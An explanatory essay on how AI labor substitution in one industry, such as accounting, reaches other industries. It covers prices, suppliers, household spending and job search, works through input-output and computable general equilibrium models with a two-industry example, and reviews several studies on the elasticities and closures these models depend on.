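# Forecasting how AI-driven labor substitution spreads across industries

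## How the loss of work in one industry reaches others

Technology that replaces workers in one industry also changes employment and prices in others. Firms that buy from the industry pay different prices, firms that sell to it receive different orders, and people whose incomes have changed spend differently. These changes are called second-order effects, as are changes in jobs or prices within the adopting industry when demand responds to the adoption. Economists calculate them mainly with input-output models, which trace purchases from industry to industry, and general equilibrium models, which also let prices and wages adjust. Both are now used to study artificial intelligence (AI), and how far to trust them depends on which effects they need to capture.

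### Five channels out of an accounting firm

Accounting is a convenient example because nearly every business buys it and AI can already do part of the work. The US industry of accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services produced about $231 billion of output in 2024, according to *Sectoral Output for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* in FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. AI has not yet shrunk the industry, whose employment index rose from 113.8 in 2024 to 115.0 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. The early signs of AI's effect are in recruitment. The US chief of PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, says it is hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists, as Stan reported in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the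 job* (2026).

If AI let accounting firms produce the same audits and tax returns with a fifth fewer hours of human work, the industry's labor coefficient, the labor it uses per unit of output, would fall by 20 percent. The effects could then spread to other industries through prices, suppliers, household spending, lost wages and the search for new jobs.

An audit that needs fewer hours costs less to produce. If the accounting firm lowers its fee, its clients' costs fall, and the clients can cut their own prices, sell more and hire. This price channel raises employment downstream, in the industries that buy from accounting firms. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, told its own auditor to pass on savings from AI and threatened to leave if it refused. The fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000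 to $357,000. A cut of that size across the whole US accounting industry would save its customers some $32 billion a year. But this is only one negotiated fee, and AI may not account for the whole cut, since KPMG had also argued that its books were simple and its auditor already knew them. The Irish Times also cited a survey in which average audit fees had risen in every European country but one. Where fees don't fall, accounting firms keep the savings as profit and their clients gain nothing.

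Cheaper accounting may also lead clients to buy more of it, which would restore some of the lost work. How much depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If fees fall 14 percent and the elasticity is 0.5, clients buy 7 percent more, and the industry still needs about 14 percent less labor than before. If the elasticity is 2, they buy 28 percent more, and employment ends slightly higher than it began. The elasticity probably differs by service. US law requires listed companies to have a certified accountant sign their reports, so a lower price will hardly change the number of audits they buy. Demand for tax and business advice has more room to grow.

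Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, followed 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. Employment fell in industries whose productivity grew quickly and rose in the industries that bought from them. The study measured total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Because that includes many improvements unrelated to automation, the result applies to AI only by analogy.

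The effect on suppliers is harder to forecast because AI adoption raises employment in some supplying industries and lowers it in others. An accounting firm that relies on AI buys more computing, and the companies that run the computers buy more electricity. With fewer staff, the firm presumably rents less office space and books fewer trips. For 2025 to 2035, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects gains of 120,400 jobs in computing infrastructure and data processing and 58,800 in utilities, and a loss of 752,100 in office and administrative support occupations (*Employment Projections*, 2026). BLS attributes the gains partly to AI and the loss partly to automation tools, including AI. These figures cover the whole economy, of which accounting firms are a small part, but they suggest that AI's suppliers will not by themselves employ everyone whom AI replaces. Autor and Salomons found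 that productivity growth in an industry had no clear effect on employment among its suppliers, though AI could differ because it needs so much equipment and power.

Households also save money, directly when tax preparation gets cheaper and indirectly when a shop with cheaper bookkeeping lowers its prices. They can spend the savings on restaurant meals or medical care, which raises employment in those industries. Other industries lose business when households change their spending, as when a family switches to an inexpensive AI tax program and stops paying a local preparer. In Autor and Salomons's data, the net effect on employment was positive, since growth in a country's total output went along with more jobs across its industries.

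Workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, which reduces demand in other industries. The median US accountant earned $81,680 in May 2024, so if 10,000 accountants earning that much lost their jobs and found no others, their households would lose about $817 million a year in wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this effect. In the model, a firm that automates keeps all the cost savings, but its rivals bear part of the resulting loss of demand. Each firm therefore has an incentive to automate more than is best for the firms as a group.

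That argument depends on who receives the money that the firm no longer pays its accountants. It goes to clients as lower fees, to computing companies as revenue, or to the firm's partners as profit. If the recipients spend as much as the accountants did, demand moves between industries without shrinking. The baseline model in *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that firm owners spend nothing on the sector's output, which makes the loss of demand as large as it can be for a given loss of wages. This is a strong simplification, but a smaller loss seems plausible because firm owners tend to save more of an extra dollar than employees do, and new spending may take time to arrive.

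Finally, displaced accountants look for work outside accounting, applying for posts as financial analysts, budget officers or office managers. Employers there can fill vacancies faster and at lower wages, which may raise employment in those industries, but people who were already applying face more competition and lower pay. This can happen without dismissals, because graduates whom accounting firms no longer recruit also have to apply elsewhere. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports on a simulated labor market in which AI systems compete with people for openings. Most dismissed workers find another job, but their searching adds to the competition for the remaining openings. The extra unemployment ranges from 7.2 percentage points when demand for products responds weakly to price to almost nothing when it responds strongly. These simulated figures are weak evidence about any actual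 economy, but they show how much the effect of job searching depends on the price channel.

Geography and skills also make it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs. New jobs may arise in other industries or places and go to other people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), and workers who lose jobs in such disruptions often suffer long-lasting losses of income. Total employment can therefore recover while many of the displaced workers remain worse off.

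### The table that records who buys from whom

To measure these channels, economists start from an input-output table, which shows what each industry buys from every other industry and what it pays in wages, profits and taxes. The encyclopedia article *Input–Output Analysis* gives a small example for an invented economy that grows wheat, makes cloth and pays households for their labor. All amounts are in dollars for one year.

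| Seller | Bought by agriculture | Bought by manufacturing | Bought by households | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 50 | 40 | 110 | 200 |
| Manufacturing | 70 | 30 | 150 | 250 |
| Households (labor) | 80 | 180 | 40 | 300 |
| Total purchases | 200 | 250 | 300 | |

A row shows where an industry's sales go. Agriculture sells $50 of wheat to itself (as seed, for instance), $40 to manufacturers and $110 to households. A column shows how an industry spends its money. Manufacturing pays $40 for wheat, $30 for its own cloth and $180 for labor, which together equal the $250 it earns. Household income and spending are also equal, at $300.

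National tables have the same layout with far more rows, and with profits and taxes next to wages. *Measuring the Nation's Economy* (Streitwieser 2011), a primer for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives figures for private service industries in 2009. These industries bought $5.6 trillion of goods and services as inputs and paid $4.8 trillion to employees and $0.9 trillion in taxes net of subsidies. The remaining $4.0 trillion was operating surplus, the return to capital. Together, these amounts equal the $15.3 trillion value of everything the industries produced.

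Industries depend on more than their direct trading partners. In an example from BEA's *Input-Output Accounts* (2021), a baker buys flour from a miller and so depends indirectly on the farmer who grew the wheat. A matrix calculation called the Leontief inverse adds up all such indirect links.

For the accounting case, the table provides starting data for four channels: the clients who pay the fees, the suppliers, household purchases and household wages. It doesn't show where dismissed accountants work next. It also covers only a single year, so it can show how much computing accounting firms bought that year, but the modeler has to add a rule to estimate how much they will buy with a fifth less human labor.

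### Industries, occupations and tasks

AI does tasks, but input-output tables record data by industry. Occupations link the two, and converting effects on tasks into effects on industries can go wrong in many ways.

Accounting is both an industry and an occupation, and most accountants work outside the industry. According to BLS's *Accountants and Auditors*, the United States had about 1.6 million accountant and auditor jobs in 2024, and only 23 percent of them were in accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll firms. The rest were in government, banks, company headquarters and many other places. Accountants and auditors hold only about 32 percent of the accounting industry's jobs, by BLS figures. Bookkeeping clerks are spread even more widely across industries. Of the 1.5 million in BLS's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, 14 percent work in professional services, 8 percent in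 construction and 7 percent in retail.

Whether a firm buys a service or employs someone to do it affects what counts as a second-order effect. When a builder pays an outside bookkeeping firm, the input-output table records a sale from accounting to construction. There is no such entry for a bookkeeper on the builder's own payroll, whose pay is part of construction's wage bill. If AI takes over the work of both bookkeepers, the job lost at the outside firm is a loss in accounting that reaches construction as a lower price, while the job lost at the builder is a direct loss in construction. An analyst who modeled a shock only to accounting would miss the direct loss, and one who saw construction employment fall might mistake it for a spillover from accounting.

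AI may do some of an occupation's tasks and leave others to workers. Clerks enter transactions, reconcile records and produce reports. Accountants also interpret those reports and explain them to clients. AI automates a task when it replaces the worker doing it, and augments the worker when it only helps with the task. One tool can do both, and the balance affects how many people an employer needs. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects software to take over routine work in both occupations. It projects 6 percent fewer bookkeeping clerks from 2025 to 2035, but 5 percent more accountants and auditors from 2024 to 2034.

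Modelers start with an occupation's exposure score, the share of its tasks that AI could do or assist, and estimate how much of that potential employers will use. They then multiply the result by the occupation's share of labor in each industry. BLS maintains a matrix of occupations within industries for this, described in its *Employment Projections Methods Overview*. For example, if AI removed a quarter of the hours of accountants and auditors, and they supplied 32 percent of the hours in accounting firms, those firms' labor coefficient (labor per unit of output) would fall by about 8 percent. The quarter is the least reliable of these numbers, because exposure scores measure what AI could do, and employers may use much less of it or use it to augment workers.

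### Forecasts, projections and how to test them

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that accounting firms will employ 8 percent fewer people in 2030. If the claim depends on stated assumptions, such as that AI removes a quarter of accountants' hours and nothing else changes, it is a conditional projection and holds only as far as those assumptions do. A scenario is one set of such assumptions, which an analyst may explore without thinking it the most likely.

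Most model results about AI are conditional projections, even when headlines present them as forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) states that its projections are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". They assume productivity growth in line with history. They also assume full employment in the final year, so they cannot show a lasting rise in unemployment from lost wages, however likely it may be. BLS also writes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that the uncertainty about AI's effects "remains very high".

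If an assumption behind a projection fails, the author can blame the assumption rather than the model. But BLS lists career counselors, state workforce agencies and policymakers who allocate training money among the users of its numbers, and they have to act as if the numbers described the future. A fair check compares the projection with what happened, then estimates how much of the error came from the assumptions and how much from the model.

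Predictions can be tested for direction (whether jobs or prices in an industry moved the way the method indicated), size (how close the predicted change was to the actual one) and ranking (whether the industries predicted to lose or gain the most did so). A method can pass one test and fail another. For example, a model might predict that accounting will lose 10 percent of its jobs, legal services will lose 5 percent and construction will gain 1 percent. If accounting actually loses 2 percent, legal services loses 1 percent and construction gains 0.2 percent, the directions and ranking are correct but every predicted change is five times too large. A college deciding which courses to expand could still use that model, but a government budgeting for unemployment benefits would be badly misled.

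A forecast can also pass a test by luck or because existing trends continue. When employment is growing in most industries, predicting growth everywhere will get the direction right for most of them. Forecasts should therefore be compared with a naive benchmark, such as the simple rule that each industry keeps its present share of jobs. A forecast must beat that benchmark to be worth making.

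## Tracing jobs and prices with input-output tables

Projections from an input-output table require a rule for how an industry's purchases change with its output. The economist Wassily Leontief, who founded the method in the 1930s, assumed that every industry combines its inputs in fixed proportions, so a bakery that doubles its output buys twice as much flour, electricity and bookkeeping, and employs twice as many people. This assumption yields two sets of equations. One gives the output and jobs that a given set of final purchases requires, and the other gives the prices that just cover every industry's costs.

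### Quantities, round by round

Divide what industry j buys from industry i by industry j's total output, and the result is an input coefficient, a_ij. The coefficients for all pairs of industries form a square matrix, A, in which each column is one industry's recipe. Let x be the list of industry outputs and f the list of final demands, meaning purchases by households, governments, investors and foreign customers. The product Ax is then everything that industries need from one another. Since all output goes either to other producers or to final buyers,

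x = Ax + f

Moving Ax to the left gives (I − A)x = f, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere and leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The solution is

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

The United Nations' *Handbook on Supply and Use Tables and Input-Output Tables* (2018) explains the Leontief inverse, (I − A)⁻¹, as a sum of rounds of purchases, I + A + A² + A³ and so on. I stands for the order itself, A for the inputs needed to fill it, A² for the inputs needed to make those inputs, and each further term for one more step back along the supply chain.

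An economy with two industries, services and goods, is enough to show how input-output tables trace jobs and prices. The simplest unit of money here is one worker's annual pay, so that each unit of wages pays for one job.

| Spending per unit of output | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Services bought | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Goods bought | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wages | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Other income (mainly profit) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
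| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose households order 100 more units of services. To produce them, service firms buy 10 units from one another and 10 from goods producers. Making those 20 units takes another 3 units of services and 5 of goods, and the next round takes 1.3 and 2.3. The rounds keep shrinking, and together with the original order they add up to 115.4 units of services and 19.2 of goods. Dividing these totals by 100 gives the first column of the Leontief inverse, and repeating the calculation for an order of goods gives the second.

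| Output needed per unit of final demand | For services | For goods |
|---|---|---|
| From services | 1.154 | 0.385 |
| From goods | 0.192 | 1.731 |

If final buyers want 100 units of each product, service firms must produce 153.8 units and goods producers 192.3. Goods output is larger because goods producers use so many goods themselves.

### From output to jobs

An industry's jobs equal its output times its labor coefficient, so services have 0.6 × 153.8 = 92.3 jobs and goods have 0.25 × 192.3 = 48.1. An employment multiplier counts the jobs in all industries needed to meet one unit of final demand. The multipliers are ℓ′(I − A)⁻¹, where ℓ′ is the list of labor coefficients written as a row. A unit of final demand for services supports 0.74 jobs. A unit for goods supports 0.66, of which 0.23 are in service firms that supply the goods producers.

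Indirect jobs, which are those in an industry's supply chain, can outnumber direct ones. In the 2009 German table used in the Cabinet Office's text, farms pay only 0.134 euros in wages per euro of output, partly because many farmers are self-employed. Counting wages along the whole supply chain raises the figure to 0.334. An extra billion euros of final demand for farm products supports about 22,800 jobs.

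These multipliers apply to changes in output, and AI can remove jobs while output stays the same. In the two-industry economy, each services job that goes directly into filling a customer's order comes with 0.23 further jobs along the supply chain (0.74 ÷ 0.60 = 1.23). If output hasn't changed, it would be a mistake to multiply nine jobs lost to AI by 1.23 and count two more losses among suppliers. *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011), a guide to the regional multipliers that BEA publishes, gives an example in which this method would be right. A tractor maker lays off 100 people because demand has fallen, and making fewer tractors takes less steel. But a firm that lays off 100 people because software now does their work, and sells as many tractors as before, still orders as much steel.

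### Prices and the supply chain

The columns of an input-output table record costs, so they give the equations for prices. Let p be the list of prices and v the list of value added per unit of output, which is everything an industry pays out other than for inputs: wages, profits and taxes. If each price just covers costs, then

p′ = p′A + v′

and solving as before gives

p′ = v′(I − A)⁻¹

The price of a product is therefore the sum of the wages, profits and taxes paid at every stage of its production. In the example, v is 0.8 for services and 0.4 for goods. The price of goods is 0.8 × 0.385 + 0.4 × 1.731 = 1, and services also cost 1. Both prices are 1 because a unit of each product is defined as the amount that one unit of money bought in the base year, so only changes from 1 are informative.

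The UN chapter suggests using the price model to trace how a higher gasoline tax affects the prices of other products. The same calculation works for AI that saves labor, except that costs fall instead of rise. Suppose AI cuts the labor in each unit of services by 10 percent, from 0.60 to 0.54, while pay per worker and other income per unit stay the same. Value added per unit of services then falls by 0.06. Service firms also buy from one another and from goods producers, whose prices fall too, so the full drop in the price of services is 0.06 × 1.154, or 6.9 percent. Goods producers haven't adopted AI, but they buy services, so their price falls by 0.06 × 0.385, or 2.3 percent.

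### Where the jobs in other industries come from

The quantity model contains no prices and the price model contains no quantities, so neither links prices to purchases. The modeler enters f directly. To estimate how cheaper services affect jobs, the modeler has to assume how buyers respond to lower prices, because the input-output table does not contain that information.

One option is to hold final demand fixed, so that buyers want the same 100 units of each product at any price. Output then stays the same in both industries. Services need 0.54 × 153.8 = 83.1 workers, 9.2 fewer than before, while goods employment doesn't change even though goods are now 2.3 percent cheaper. Buyers pay 9.2 less for the same products, which equals the wages of the workers who lost their jobs.

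Another option is to hold spending on each product constant, which amounts to an elasticity of demand of one. Buyers then use the savings to raise their purchases to 107.4 units of services and 102.4 of goods. Services lose 4.1 jobs instead of 9.2, and goods gain 1.4.

| | Before AI | After AI, same quantities bought | After AI, same money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of services | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
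| Price of goods | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Services output | 153.8 | 153.8 | 163.3 |
| Goods output | 192.3 | 192.3 | 197.8 |
| Services jobs | 92.3 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| Goods jobs | 48.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| All jobs | 140.4 | 131.2 | 137.7 |

The last two columns use the same technology, input-output table and prices, but different assumptions about demand. The extra purchases arise only because of the demand assumption. The input-output table links prices across industries and determines how those purchases spread: about 1.0 of the 1.4 new goods jobs comes from final buyers taking more of the cheaper goods, and 0.4 from service firms needing more supplies. If a model like this led to a headline such as "AI in services creates jobs in manufacturing", the result would reflect the demand assumption.

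Spending also stays constant only if owners spend their added income as readily as workers would have spent the lost wages. In the last column, total income is still 200, but wages are 2.7 lower than before AI and other income is 2.7 higher, because owners earn the same amount per unit on more units.

With a less generous assumption, the effect on goods turns negative. Bess and Ambargis distinguish Type I multipliers, which count only purchases from suppliers, from Type II multipliers, which add what employees buy with their pay. Suppose service firms keep their prices unchanged and their owners save the whole gain, while households spend all their wages, half on each product, and other spending stays the same. Each lost wage then reduces sales, which removes more wages. After all the rounds, services have lost 20.4 jobs and goods 6.4. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes the same mechanism and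 makes the same extreme assumption about owners. The result should count as a bad case, not a central one. Bess and Ambargis cite economists who argue that regional models that include household spending should not be used at all.

*A few things you always wanted to know about input-output multipliers* (Sancho, 2026) shows that the same fixed recipes can give very different output multipliers depending on how spending is treated. Sancho used Spain's 2020 table, with 62 industries, to calculate the effect of the government buying one more unit of each industry's product. The standard calculation, which ignores how the government pays, gives an average multiplier of 1.51. The average is −0.15 when the government borrows and investment shrinks to make room, 1.44 when it raises taxes on production, and −0.07 when it cuts its other purchases. For legal and accounting services alone, the standard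 multiplier is 1.56, and the other three are 0.16, 1.74 and 0.24, in the same order. The borrowing result depends on a crude assumption that private investment gives way to the new deficit, and Sancho concedes that static models handle investment badly.

### Buying AI changes the recipe

So far the example has treated AI as if it cost nothing. A service firm that uses AI pays for software and computing, and in the model those payments add to the coefficients in A. If each unit of services now requires 0.02 units of AI services, counted as output of the services industry, the coefficient for services bought by services rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Service prices then fall by 4.7 percent and goods prices by 1.6 percent, and both declines are about a third smaller than before. With final demand fixed, services lose 7.3 jobs instead of 9.2, and goods gain 0.15 because producing AI services takes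 some goods.

This version assumes that AI suppliers divide their spending as an average service firm does, with a large share going to wages. A company that runs data centers spends far more on equipment and electricity and far less on staff, so the calculation probably puts too many of the new jobs in services. A better calculation would give AI its own row and column in the table and account for where the AI comes from. Bess and Ambargis call purchases from outside the area under study leakages, because the jobs they support are elsewhere. For most countries, a large part of spending on AI would be leakage.

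In *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks*, Jackson and Kanik (2019) argue that automation differs from other technical progress because industries start buying robots and software in place of labor. In their model, as these products improve, more industries buy them, the network of purchases becomes denser, and the makers of automation and their suppliers become more central to the economy. They argue that traditional input-output analysis gives an "erroneous view" of such advances because it treats inputs as complements, each needed in a fixed amount. Their paper is theoretical, so it predicts the direction of changes in the input-output table but not their size.

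Published tables lag well behind changes in how industries produce. BEA's current regional multipliers combine regional data for 2024 with national input-output data for 2017. The national data show the mix of inputs industries used years before offices began using generative AI.

### What the method holds fixed

The textbook *Foundations of Input–Output Analysis* (Miller and Blair, 2022) sets out the model's equations and assumptions. Economists who use the method know the assumptions well, but how each one affects a projection about AI is less obvious.

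Fixed recipes rule out substitution, so the method can't predict how far firms will replace staff with AI software as the software gets cheaper. The modeler can enter a new recipe, as in the examples above, but has to get it from another source. Customers' recipes can change too. A builder who replaces an outside bookkeeper with an AI program buys less accounting per house, and a model that changes only the accounting industry's column will miss this. Some economists have begun to loosen the recipes. *Impact of Automation on Employment and Productivity* (Koller, Luptacik and Nezinsky, 2026), for example, lets automation equipment replace workers within an input-output model.

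The method also assumes that every firm in an industry uses the same mix of inputs. Bess and Ambargis use the example of a winery that has installed solar panels and no longer buys electricity as other wineries do. AI is likely to make such differences common for years. Some accounting firms will have automated much of their bookkeeping while others have barely begun, so an average coefficient may describe neither group.

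The price equation sets price equal to cost, so it assumes full pass-through, meaning that prices fall by the whole cost saving. According to the UN chapter, this requires perfect competition, with many sellers and buyers, free entry and full information. Auditing is far from perfectly competitive. KPMG had to threaten to leave its auditor before the fee came down. If service firms in the example passed on only half of their saving, services prices would fall by 3.5 percent and goods prices by 1.2 percent. With money spending constant, goods would gain 0.7 jobs, half as many as with full pass-through, and services would lose 6.8.

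Input-output models assume that suppliers can always produce more at the same cost and hire more people at the same wage. In Bess and Ambargis's example, a maker of alpaca clothing gets more orders and hires the extra staff at the going wage. This assumption is reasonable for a small firm in a slack labor market. For AI, it is most doubtful for upstream suppliers, because a surge of orders for chips, electricity and data centers may raise prices and waiting times before it raises employment.

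Bess and Ambargis report that many people treat the results as upper bounds because these assumptions tend to exaggerate the effects of a new project. That reading suits a new factory or stadium, where the question is how many jobs extra spending will bring, but it doesn't suit AI. In the two-industry example, the change in goods employment ranged from a loss of 6.4 to a gain of 1.4 depending on the demand assumption, and neither number is an upper or lower bound on the actual change.

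Leaving out wages may matter most for employment. The 9.2 service workers who lose their jobs in the fixed-demand case drop out of the model, so they don't apply for jobs at goods producers or affect anyone's pay. In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, wages fall for workers whose tasks machines can do, which gives employers a reason to keep them longer. This slows automation, most of all where displaced workers have few good alternatives. Changes in relative wages also affect industries that neither buy from nor sell to the one that automated, an effect no chain of purchases in an input-output table could produce.

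### The short-run defense

Defenders of the method reply that its assumptions are tolerable over short periods because a firm's suppliers and ways of working change gradually, so last year's mix of inputs is a fair guide to next year's. The UN chapter concedes that critics may find the assumptions weak, but holds that the analysis can at least show the size of the effects to expect in the short term. That argument concerns assigning carbon emissions to products, which mostly involves tracing existing purchases. Projecting how jobs will respond to a new technology relies more heavily on the assumptions. *Input-output tables*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the United Nations' international standard for national accounts, instead defends the method for changes in demand small enough that average coefficients still describe the new situation.

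It is hard to say how long the short term is in an input-output model with no time dimension. According to Bess and Ambargis, some analysts assume that the effects take a year because the table covers a year, but the actual period varies. Sancho instead thinks it most prudent to assume that all adjustments, fast and slow, have already taken place.

The price model makes this difficulty worse for AI. Fixed recipes are most believable in the first months after a change, before firms reorganize, but full pass-through is most believable years later, once competitors have adopted the same tools and customers have renegotiated contracts. A projection that combines the two, as the example above does, doesn't describe any particular date, so it is more useful for measuring how strongly industries depend on one another than for forecasting a given year.

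New shocks may also arrive before the effects of earlier ones have fully spread. Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, simulated a network of US firms whose productivity keeps changing at random. When new changes arrived before the network had finished adjusting to earlier ones, total output fluctuated about a tenth as much as when every change took full effect at once. Much of that difference arises because random gains and losses cancel out, whereas AI would mostly raise productivity. The simulation is therefore better evidence that AI's effects would be delayed than that they would be smaller in the end.

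The best argument for the method is its detail. BEA offers multipliers for 376 industries, enough to distinguish businesses that use very different amounts of electricity, computing or accountants' work. Bess and Ambargis note that models that let prices respond are so complex that economists usually run them with far fewer industries.

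## Letting prices, wages and demand adjust: general equilibrium models

A general equilibrium model starts from the same input-output table but also lets buyers respond to prices, firms replace one input with another, and workers who lose their jobs compete for other jobs. Economists call a version solved numerically with national data a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model. It has a price for every product and a wage for every kind of worker, and a computer searches for the prices and wages at which supply equals demand in all markets at once.

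### Where the extra workers come from

The two-industry economy shows why counting jobs requires modeling all those markets. AI has cut the labor in each unit of services by 10 percent, so services cost 6.9 percent less and goods 2.3 percent less. If buyers respond strongly, with a price elasticity of 2 for each product, final purchases rise from 100 units each to 115.4 for services and 104.8 for goods. Once suppliers have also met the added demand, services have gained 1.4 jobs and goods 2.8.

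But total employment has risen from 140.4 to 144.6, and the calculation has no limit on the number of workers available. If another 4.2 people aren't available, employers compete for the existing workers, wages and prices rise, and buyers cut back until the number of jobs matches the number of workers.

The simplest way to add that limit is to fix employment at 140.4. If buyers again always divide their money evenly between the two products, total spending has to rise by about 2 percent, measured in units of a worker's annual pay, for everyone to have a job. Services then lose 2.4 jobs and goods gain 2.4. Total employment doesn't change because the modeler fixed it in advance.

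| Assumption | Change in services jobs | Change in goods jobs | Change in all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers want the same quantities | −9.2 | 0.0 | −9.2 |
| Buyers spend the same money | −4.1 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Buyers respond with an elasticity of 2 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +4.2 |
| Spending rises until all are employed | −2.4 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

The last row assumes that service workers can move into goods production at the same pay. If nobody can change industry, and total spending and profit per unit are the same as in that row, wages adjust instead. Pay falls 9 percent in services and rises 18 percent in goods, because service firms produce more and need more supplies from the goods industry, which cannot hire. Actual workers are somewhere between these extremes, so the model also needs a number for how readily people change industry.

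### Building the model

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, built a CGE model of Australia that is a good example of how economists construct one. They used an older model to project 2019 input-output and employment data to 2050 without generative AI. This projection, which covers 45 industries and 97 occupations, is their base year. Most CGE models use a past year as the base, but Lennox and Dixon used a projection because they study the long run.

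The models also use production functions, equations that give an industry's output from its inputs. Modelers nest these functions by grouping inputs into bundles, each with its own elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. An elasticity of zero gives Leontief's fixed proportions. In the Australian model, each industry combines its materials with a bundle of labor and capital in fixed proportions. Within that bundle, buildings and vehicles can replace tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, and tasks can replace one another with the same elasticity. For each task, the firm picks the cheapest of three methods: a worker alone, a worker using AI, or equipment running AI. The number of workers AI replaces therefore depends on wages and the prices of AI and equipment.

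A single representative household buys the products with the wages and capital income that firms pay out, less what it saves, so lost wages reduce its purchases and higher profits raise them. Its elasticity of substitution between products is 0.9, slightly below one, the value at which each product would keep its share of the budget when prices change.

Lennox and Dixon follow the usual practice of treating imported and domestic versions of a product as imperfect substitutes, which economists call the Armington assumption. They set the elasticity of substitution between the two versions at 2, so if imported machinery becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to Australian machinery, the ratio of imported to domestic purchases rises by 2 percent. If buyers saw the two versions as identical, a tiny price difference could shift all purchases to the cheaper one.

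Markets in the model have to clear, so the output of each product must equal what industries, households, investors and foreigners buy, and the number of accountants employers want must equal the number available. Only relative prices matter, so the modeler sets one of them, here the consumer price index, to 1 and measures the rest against it.

The modeler then calibrates the equations, choosing their weights so that the model reproduces the base year. Calibration supplies the weights but not the elasticities. In the most common type of production function, labor's share of an industry's cost is

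labor share = b × (w/P)^(1−σ)

where b is the weight on labor, w the wage, P the industry's unit cost and σ the elasticity of substitution. Base-year prices all equal 1, so the share equals b whatever σ is. An industry that spends 60 percent of its costs on labor in the base year fits an elasticity of 0.5 as well as one of 3. If wages later rise 10 percent relative to unit cost, labor's share goes to 63 percent in one case and 50 percent in the other. One year's table cannot tell the modeler which to expect, so the elasticities have to come from other studies or from judgment.

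Finally, the modeler changes the technology and solves for the new equilibrium. Lennox and Dixon base the change on exposure scores, which they interpret as AI's long-run technical potential. They report the difference between two equilibria roughly two decades apart, and the model does not describe the transition between them.

### Three elasticities that decide who gains

Not all of the elasticities matter equally. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, derive a formula for relative wages that needs only three. Take two occupations, o and n, and write ŵ for the ratio of the new wage to the old and P̂ for the ratio of the new to the old unit cost of what the occupation produces. In the simplest version of their model,

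ln(ŵₒ/ŵₙ) = (σ − ψ)/(κ + σ − 1) × ln(P̂ₒ/P̂ₙ)

Here σ measures how easily machines replace workers within an occupation, ψ how strongly buyers respond when the occupation's output gets cheaper, and κ how readily workers change occupation. If σ is larger than ψ, replacement outweighs the extra demand, and relative pay falls in the occupation whose costs fall most. If ψ is larger, its relative pay rises. A high κ shrinks the effect in either direction, because workers who change occupation spread part of it to other occupations.

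If AI cuts the cost of clerical work by 10 percent relative to driving, clerks' pay falls 1.7 percent relative to drivers' at the values Carpena and Galle use (σ = 2.1, ψ = 1.34 and κ = 3.6). If clerks could hardly change occupations at all (κ = 1), their relative pay would fall 3.7 percent. With κ back at 3.6 and ψ raised to 2.5, it would rise 0.9 percent. The sign of the forecast therefore depends on whether σ or ψ is larger, and economists know neither number well.

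The evidence for the three values is uneven. Carpena and Galle took ψ from an earlier study of equipment. They estimated κ from the occupations of US workers in 2000 and 2007, and got 4.7 for workers under 33, 3.6 for the middle group and 2.9 for those over 46. The standard errors run from 1.3 to 3.0, so the decline with age is at most suggestive. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) reports an average estimate of 3.1 from 1980 and 2000 data, which gives some support to the general size of κ. Carpena and Galle found no direct estimate of σ for language models, so they assumed a range from 0.9 to 3, based partly on older technologies. They placed each occupation within that range according to whether its workers mostly delegate tasks to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, or work through them with it.

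With these values, real wages rise in all nine occupation groups, from about 3.5 percent for scientific technicians to 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers. Technicians' share of employment falls 2.5 percent, while that of mechanics and transport workers grows almost 1.5 percent. Employment shifts more than relative wages do because workers' estimated mobility between occupations is fairly high.

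Carpena and Galle's finding that everyone gains applies to one particular shock. They took its size from a 2023 experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25 percent faster, and today's systems are several generations newer. In the paper's illustrations, if the affected occupation accounts for only a tenth of spending, its real pay falls once σ reaches about 2.

Wages also depend on who makes the AI, which the formula leaves out. In Carpena and Galle's model, machines come from the same general output as everything else. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes that people make the AI, so its spread draws workers out of other production. In that model, the wages of two groups of workers diverge only because one group helps produce AI.

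### What the modeler holds fixed

A model with more unknowns than equations has no single solution, so the modeler has to set some quantities outside the model. The choice of which quantities to set is called the closure. Lennox and Dixon fix total employment, the rate of return on capital, and the trade balance as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The capital stock then adjusts to the amount firms want at that return, and households save enough to pay for it.

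Changing a model's closure, meaning which variables are held fixed and which adjust, can change the results a great deal. In a model of a US trade war that Baqaee built with Hannes Malmberg, US consumption falls by 0.6 percent if the capital stock is fixed and can fall by 2.6 percent if it adjusts (Baqaee 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*).

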